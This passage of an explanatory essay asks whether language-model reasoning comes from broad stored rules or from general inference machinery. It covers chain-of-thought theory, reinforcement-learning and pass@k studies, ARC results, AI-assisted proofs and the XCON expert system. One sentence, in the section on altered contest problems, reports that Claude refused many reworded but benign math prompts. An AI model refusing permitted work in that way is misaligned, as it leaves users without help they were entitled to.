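| About *n* | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, and possibly more | Can follow the cups |
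| About *n*² | Some problems that need a longer search | Can check the one-way roads |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

The two negative examples depend on standard conjectures. The cup problem is among the hardest in the class NC¹, whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input grows, just as the number of merging rounds does. A transformer without written steps fails on it only if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

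Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction moved. Attention adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then finds the last token written at that position, which records the symbol now on the tape. With no limit on the number of written steps, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes, so they can compute anything a computer can.

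Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for basic mathematical problems. A transformer of constant size can solve problems of any length by writing out a derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. These problems include a kind of arithmetic that transformers probably can't do in a single pass.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer, and they note that a polynomial number of steps may be far too many to run in practice.

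### A loop around the same network

Chain of thought adds no new parts to the network. The same weights produce every token, and programmers wrote the loop that runs the model again for each one. MYCIN's engine also ran in a loop and kept a record of its conclusions. For a language model, the text is that record.

This loop is general, since it works for any subject, but it is old machinery that training did not create. It also makes the breadth view more plausible, because a table of 50 simple rules can follow the cups indefinitely if something keeps applying it. A model that solves long problems in writing might need nothing more sophisticated inside.

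The two loops differ in reliability and in how they choose the next step. MYCIN never misapplied a rule, whereas a model can get a swap wrong. Unless it checks its work, even rare mistakes add up over 1,000 swaps, as small doubts did in Cyc's hundred-step arguments. MYCIN could also afford to try every relevant rule. A model writing a proof has far too many possible next steps for that, so it has to choose well. (Whether the written steps show how the model really reached its answer is a separate problem.)

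### How reinforcement learning rewards good reasoning

Developers improve these choices with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. They usually start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. It then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

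advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of including a success, so the method teaches it little about the problems it most needs to learn. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*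 (2026) argues that the effort needed to find new solutions grows exponentially when the base model rarely produces one.

### Counting repeated attempts

To find out whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, researchers compare trained models with their base models using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

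pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 5% success rate, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%.

Training can therefore make a model better when it gets one attempt at each problem but worse when it gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% but lowers the other to zero. With enough attempts, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

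| Attempts | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning on six sets of mathematical problems, and ran similar tests on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

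A model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they had.

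*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training can make a model lose solutions, mostly to problems that the base model solves very rarely. Those solutions seldom appear during training, so they aren't reinforced while the model shifts towards what works on other problems. In an experiment with 3,000 problems, keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems preserved the rare solutions.

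### Longer training and larger models

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short, or that the base models already knew the subjects too well. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and took measures to keep its attempts varied. It argues that reinforcement learning can greatly extend a model's reasoning in areas its base model had not mastered.

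*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Across about 3,400 questions in mathematics and other subjects, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model did not, but failed on 175 that its base model solved.

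Some of these gains and losses are due to luck. If a model solves a question once in *n* attempts on average, it has about a 37% chance of failing every time in *n* attempts. But luck should affect both models about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one. There were also exceptions. The first version of ProRL stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle even at the largest number of attempts tested.

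Testing larger models hasn't settled the question either. Wu and colleagues also found more losses than gains in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, though the differences were small. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and concluded that both sides are partly right. They describe a "discovery" phase, which extends what the model can solve, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase. But they also describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which suggests that at least some of the ability was already in the base model.

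The timing of reinforcement learning may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying it to a model partway through its initial training improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. The pass@32 gain is evidence of more than sharpening, though the model before reinforcement learning might match the later model's score if given more than 32 attempts.

Cai and colleagues got a clearer improvement by adding outside help. Ordinary reinforcement learning on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then tried three rounds in which a teacher model wrote solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what the model being trained could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The few worked examples apparently supplied what the models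 couldn't find by themselves.

### Learning to combine known functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as "func_16", so that the model couldn't guess what they did. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab".

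The experiment had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B learned each function separately from worked examples, until it could apply the function from its name alone.
2. Reinforcement learning then gave it problems that combined two functions, with a reward only for the right final string. The researchers kept some functions out of this stage and used them for the test.

After the second stage, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although the model had been trained only on combinations of two. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to two-function problems also left that accuracy near zero, never above 2.6%.

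The gap on hard problems widened with more attempts. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the earlier one grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that studies like Yue's mostly used problems the base models could already solve, so training did little to reward new skills.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99, as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems, and 35% after it practised combining string functions. A model that had the same practice but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

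Reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability that Llama had lost. Llama could probably follow nested functions before the experiment began, and training on single functions may have taught it to ignore the nesting, which was its most common mistake after the first stage. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which studied a model with a fully known training history, makes this less likely as a general explanation. A transformer first learned simple steps for rewriting strings of symbols, and reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. After that, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts, but only if the initial training had organised the steps into usable procedures.

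Models seem to need practice in combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks, but that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills too.

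These results conflict with Yue's less than they seem to, because making familiar steps more reliable can let a model solve new problems. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct choices in a row and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate for each choice to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but in practice it couldn't complete the solution. The model can learn to make better choices by training on short problems, which it solves often enough to earn rewards.

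Pass@*k* can't give an absolute answer to whether an ability is new, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. It only measures what a model can do within *k* attempts.

### Knowing when to use a step

If base models already know the steps, training may mostly teach them when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building hybrids of base models and their trained versions:

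1. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, according to its activations. These correspond to kinds of step, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, they found a vector that makes the *base* model take that kind of step when they add it to the base model's activations.
3. The base model then wrote the solution while the trained model ran alongside it. Where the two would have written different tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

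For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models on mathematical problems. On one set, for example, the largest base model scored 61%, the hybrid 82% and the trained model 96%. The researchers added vectors at only 5–12% of tokens. Two of the hybrids closed only 20–28% of the gap when the researchers chose the category at random, compared with about 77% when the trained model's activations determined it.

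This is good evidence that the base models could already take most of these steps. But the hybrid relies on the trained model to identify where the base model would go wrong, which may be much of the difficulty. The method also worked poorly for other kinds of training, recovering only about 11% of the difference for distilled models and about 20% for a model that had learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Those models may have learned new kinds of step, as Venhoff and colleagues suggest, or the vectors may have failed to capture the steps.

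In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forward from the starting number or backward from the result. The model chose between them at random at first. After reinforcement learning, it reached at least 95% accuracy on harder puzzles, mainly because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. A model that knew only one method reached 50–60% after the same kind of training. The researchers saw no new methods appear.

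Reinforcement learning can improve more than reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy on direct factual recall by about 15 percentage points in models with up to 72 billion parameters. This suggests that models store many facts they can't reliably retrieve, and that training can improve retrieval without adding any machinery for inference.

### Is choosing a step knowledge or machinery?

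If Yue and colleagues are right, most of a model's reasoning ability comes from its initial training on text. That would count against the idea that reinforcement learning builds a new kind of inference, but it wouldn't establish the breadth view. Initial training also produces induction heads and other general operations, and the text includes many worked solutions, which Ruis and colleagues found to influence mathematical answers.

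If Yuan and colleagues are right, a model can learn to combine skills in one task and use that ability in another, which is the kind of reuse the machinery view predicts. The model still needs the individual skills first, as the failure on Countdown shows. Programs have also always applied one function to the result of another, so this result doesn't support the full machinery view.

Choosing which rules to apply is one of the jobs of an inference engine, so learning when to use known steps is more than a minor addition. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes the success of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to the recombination of familiar, reusable steps. On this view, choosing steps is itself a general skill, and it matters more in longer problems. Language models could not have produced their recent proofs without it, however many theorems they had stored.

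Lenat and Feigenbaum would have replied that knowing when to use a method is also knowledge. Krishnamurthy's experiment supports this view, because the model learned what amounts to two simple rules: work forward if the puzzle gives the starting number, and backward if the starting number is the unknown. A model could become good at choosing methods by learning thousands of such rules, each for a different kind of problem.

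The answer depends on how widely a model can reuse its ability to choose steps. Yuan found that training on string tasks transferred to Countdown, which suggests a general skill, though both tasks are small formal puzzles. Venhoff's hybrids also needed only a few kinds of step, but the researchers tested them only on mathematics. They could train the step-choosing part on mathematics alone, then use it to guide a base model through legal or medical problems. If the base model improved as much as it did in mathematics, choosing steps would be a general skill. If each subject needed its own training, the breadth view would explain how a model chooses steps as well as how it knows facts.

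## How models do on problems unlike those they have seen

A model that relies on stored answers and narrow rules should do badly on problems unlike anything in its training text, while general machinery should still work. Such problems separate the breadth view from the machinery view more sharply than any other test based only on a model's answers.

It is hard to say whether a problem is unlike those a model has seen, because it can be new in one way and familiar in another. "Nina has 17 marbles and loses 9" may never have appeared in print, but every model has trained on thousands of sums like it. An unpublished puzzle may belong to a type that developers train their models on. Even a theorem that nobody has proved may be provable with published methods.

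### Familiar problems with the details changed

Researchers first tested this by editing problems that models could already solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned questions from a popular set of school math word problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version, but all the models did worse when the numbers changed.

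Adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. The models may have learned the heuristic that every number in a word problem is needed for the answer, which is nearly always true in textbooks.

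Newer models do much better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The changes hardly affected most of the frontier models, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the largest average drop in accuracy was 54%, and some changes reduced accuracy by as much as 100%.

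The alterations changed the text but not the mathematics, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain these failures. A second experiment provided similar evidence, as models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on later problems when they had to solve several unrelated ones in a row. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* attributes this to attention, which has to pick out the relevant words from an increasing amount of earlier reasoning.

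The arithmetic of attention shows how that could happen. In the earlier example, a head put 88% of its attention on the matching word "doctor", nearly 12% on "physician" and 0.6% on 20 unrelated words combined. With 20,000 unrelated words and the same scores, the unrelated words would together get 86% and "doctor" 13%. This weakness in the machinery can make a model fail at a task it can otherwise do.

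Success on altered problems is weaker evidence of new reasoning machinery. It rules out memorised answers, but a model that had learned many flexible rules for contest mathematics would also succeed.

### Puzzles that need almost no facts

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, to measure this.

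Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to colour the largest shape red and delete everything else. With ten colours, there are 10^100 ways to fill a 10 × 10 grid, so random guessing is very unlikely to work. The puzzles require only basic concepts, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the rule changes with each puzzle.

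ARC is attractive for comparing the two views because knowing more facts about the world helps a model little on it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that language models scored over 90% on many parts of a standard knowledge test but under 20% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. It concludes that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are separate challenges.

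Models have since become very good at both. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Some of that rise may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, warns that models can overfit even carefully built puzzle sets once developers collect training data aimed at them. Grid puzzles suit reinforcement learning because a computer can generate many of them and check the answers. A model that had learned 100 common rules for grids, such as "complete the symmetry", could apply two in a row in 10,000 ways. A test puzzle could then be new to the model even though it had practised every rule the puzzle uses.

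### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed grids with interactive environments that resemble small video games without instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report written before the release, says these environments require exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. It also describes a scoring method meant to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions.

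When ARC Prize released the environments in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1%. The November scores come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), which covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Model | Test setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models | Standard | Under 1% |
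| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points even though the model was the same, so the difference must come from the setup. As with chain of thought, some of a network's apparent competence depends on the programs around it.

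Models scored close to zero when the format was new and did very well after developers had eight months to prepare for it. The breadth view predicts this improvement if developers trained their models on similar environments. But the models were also improving quickly at many other things during those months, and a better general ability to explore and plan would have raised the scores too. Developers don't publish the training data of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

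A fairer test would use an unfamiliar format and a model that had finished training before anyone outside the test team knew about the format. The March results come close to that, and they offer little evidence that models of the time had general reasoning machinery. Testing whether November's models are different would require another new format.

### A very small network

One network did well on some of these puzzles with almost no knowledge of the world. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzles, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On both, it outscored most language models at the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

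The network keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers for its intermediate calculations. It updates those numbers, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process with the same two layers. If it does this 20 times, it applies 40 layers of processing to the puzzle.

More complicated designs did worse. The model's predecessor, which had 27 million parameters and two networks that ran at different speeds, generalised less well. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that using several sets of working numbers reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%. It also reports that the predecessor learned from only about 1,000 examples, with no initial training on text and no chain of thought.

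This is good evidence that such puzzles don't require broad knowledge, and that a small amount of machinery, used repeatedly, can solve many of them. But it isn't evidence of general machinery, because the network learned each kind of puzzle by practising it and can't read a sentence or name a city. If a network this small and specialised can outscore most large language models on ARC, a moderate ARC score is weak evidence about whether a system can reason about anything else.

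The large models have since risen from 3% to 95.8% on the puzzles where the tiny network scored 8%. Facts about the world can't have helped much with coloured grids, so they must have gained better reasoning machinery, more rules for this kind of puzzle, or both.

### Where the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from

New mathematics is a stronger test than any puzzle set, because a model cannot have been trained on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs by not much more than √*n* from the number expected if each number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime.

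In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that he was fairly sure a proof of such a problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas.

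Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, is closer to a new connection. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, which applies to a related problem about equations over finite number systems. The basic trick is as follows:

1. To show that an equation has few solutions, construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and make each zero a repeated one, with multiplicity *m*.
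2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats.
3. There are therefore at most *D*/*m* solutions. If the degree is 1,000 and each zero has multiplicity 10, for example, there can be no more than 100.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. The proof uses theta lifts as the counterpart. They are an established construction that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and each lift corresponds to one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 if *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

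Both the method and the tool were therefore known, and the surprise was how the proof combined them. Alpöge also mentions simple new ideas from Fourier analysis, so the proof does more than combine known work. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a Quanta article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

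Some of the ideas came from Alpöge, who says he guided Claude to the right simplified problem, after which it "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, 41 days before the proof was finished. Konstantin Kakaes, who wrote the Quanta article that Torres summarises, contrasts these months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which each came from a single prompt.

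A fuller judgement will have to wait for a version of the proof that people can follow. The current proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirms it with independent checks and begins a guide for human readers, including a census of the published results the proof uses. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says mathematicians will probably need years to distil the ideas.

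### Old techniques and a strange new code

The origins of another proof from the same month are easier to see. It concerns two functions of a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids too, changing every minus sign in the determinant's formula to plus gives the permanent. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but since the late 1970s researchers had suspected that permanents are much harder. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

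Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). Without the constant, this equals *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n* because the exponent keeps growing.

In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists the ingredients of Anthropic's proof. A variant of Volker Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum" splits the problem into two cases. One is handled by a rank argument, based on the number of independent rows in a grid, and the other by diagonalization, a technique Fortnow surveyed in 2000. Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from every item on a list by making it differ from the first item in one place, from the second in another, and so on.

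The proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, although a long-running research programme had tried to use that field to separate the permanent from the determinant. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that both companies' proofs seem to compress the problem in a difficult way and then finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". If the two models worked independently, the similarity suggests that anyone who knew the techniques well enough could already have found the right combination, though human specialists had missed it for more than 40 years.

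Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point in a network. The best earlier method took time proportional to *n* × α(*n*), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any practical network. The new one takes time proportional to *n* without relying on random choices, a result researchers had wanted for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then checked and simplified the work. It is clearer here than in Alpöge's case who had the ideas, but their account doesn't show how far those ideas depart from earlier algorithms.

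The best candidate for a new approach is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Such proofs use codes, which write information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can detect errors. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction, and that this code is neither of the two she would have expected. She was reacting on the first night, and a recursive construction could still have familiar parts, but the proof is hard to describe as a combination of two known techniques.

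### Breadth and depth

Elliptic curves are a case at the other extreme. These are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and a curve's rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Manon Bischoff reports in Scientific American (*AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*) that Claude beat mathematicians' record in days, after they had searched for years.

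In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported on the contest under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a mathematics forum, reported that Elkies and two colleagues had retaken the record, at 32. Faster searching with a known method produced new curves but left open whether ranks have a limit.

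In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao drew a distinction that fits this case. One chapter of the interview is titled "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper". Proofs since then have weakened that view to different degrees. The elliptic curves fit it well, and VP ≠ VNP is a deep result that relies partly on old techniques. The Unique Games proof fits it worst.

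Another chapter of the interview is about selection bias in reports of AI discoveries. Companies announce the problems their models solve, and these may be the problems that suit the models. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a sign of powerful AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof.

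### How wide knowledge can produce something new

None of these proofs could have come from retrieving an answer, but the breadth view can better explain them as new combinations of known techniques. Suppose mathematics has 10,000 techniques and a specialist knows 200 of them. The techniques form about 50 million pairs, and one specialist can try 19,900. Even if 1,000 specialists all knew different pairs, they would cover only 40% of the pairs and less than 1% of the combinations of three techniques.

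A model that knows all 10,000 can reach combinations that no person has been able to try. Some of them will solve open problems, and those solutions will be new even though every ingredient was already known. Lenat and Feigenbaum similarly argued that broad knowledge would help through analogies to distant fields. Carrying Stepanov's argument over to the whole numbers is one such analogy.

A new result doesn't by itself refute the breadth view or show that knowledge is enough. A model can't work through all of the roughly 170 billion combinations of three techniques, so it has to recognise the few that are promising. It must also carry out a very long argument without losing track. A proof checker helps the model catch mistakes, but not choose what to try next.

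Researchers could train a model only on mathematics written before 1969, when Stepanov published his method, and see whether it reinvents the method. This would separate the contributions of learned knowledge and general machinery better than more proofs would. If the model succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence for general machinery than combining techniques it already knows. A failure would be much less informative, because the model might have had too little text to learn from.

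### Mistakes on easy questions

The same generation of models still makes mistakes that people don't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), from researchers at Google, has 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try.

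Chance could produce much of that drop, though it looks like evidence of narrow rules that fail when the details change. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five versions of a question right only 86% of the time. Narrow rules would instead make the model fail on the same variant repeatedly.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. A model that misreads a picture will go wrong however well it reasons, so we can learn little about inference from these errors. They do show that models' abilities have developed unevenly. People who can prove hard theorems can nearly always read a simple picture, but models seem to acquire the two abilities separately, as the breadth view predicts.

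Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The mathematical results also reflect best performance, because one correct proof is enough no matter how many attempts failed.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a broader version of this complaint in an interview with Patel in November 2025, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and thought that models were like the first but more extreme.

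Patel developed the point in an essay the following month. He observed that developers were paying for many specialised training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. People don't need a special course for every program they might use at work. He argued that most of this training would be unnecessary if models had a strong general ability to learn.

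Models train on far more words than people encounter. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million in 20 years. A model trained on 10 trillion words has processed about 45,000 times as many. One reply is that evolution prepared people to learn, so the comparison leaves out most of their training. Sutskever answers that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which evolution can't have prepared them for.

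Over the past year, models said to resemble an over-trained student have proved theorems that no student could, which has weakened the practical side of Sutskever's argument. Still, developers can train models most intensively in mathematics and programming, because computers can check the answers. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, their success in mathematics would be compatible with Sutskever's argument.

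Sutskever and Patel were describing how models learn, which is only indirect evidence about what happens inside them afterwards. A model could need a huge number of examples to learn an operation that then works on any content, as the attention heads that copy and match tokens do. Skills trained one at a time can also still transfer. For example, reinforcement learning on string puzzles helped with a number game.

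Developers could measure transfer directly by counting how many practice problems each successive model needs to learn a new skill. The simplest version of the breadth view predicts that this number will fall only for skills related to those the model already has. If it also fell for unrelated skills, the models would be getting better at learning in general, and developers could start to stop using some of the training environments.

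## Can a very large collection of simple rules be understood?

A rule such as "if the patient is male, the patient is not pregnant" takes a few seconds to read. If the breadth view is right, much of a language model's competence comes from rules about that simple. Their simplicity should help mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. But people have struggled with large collections of simple rules, even when they wrote every rule themselves.

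### XCON's 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, let customers combine parts so freely that some orders lacked essential components and others contained parts that didn't work together. In 1979 John McDermott and several associates at Carnegie Mellon University developed an expert system, later called XCON, that checked and completed each order and worked out where every component should go in the cabinets.

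The first three figures in the table come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). The right-hand column gives the number of possible pairs of rules, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* rules, because any two rules might affect each other.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
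| 1980, when DEC received it | 750 | 281,000 |
| About a year later | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| By 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

The number of rules grew about eightfold, while the number of pairs grew almost seventyfold. About half the rules also changed every year, or roughly 60 a week at the 1987 size. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues report that it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

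Polit attributes the early difficulties to a lack of training. Most of the first maintainers were engineers with little experience of AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later gave its trainees a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, so preparing someone to maintain the rules took about a year, even though anyone could read them. But inexperience doesn't easily explain why XCON kept getting harder to change after DEC had several years of practice and a trained staff.

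Interactions between rules better explain the difficulty, because anyone who adds a rule has to work out what else it might affect. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes this problem in another working system, which turned astronomers' proposals into detailed parameters for planning and scheduling.

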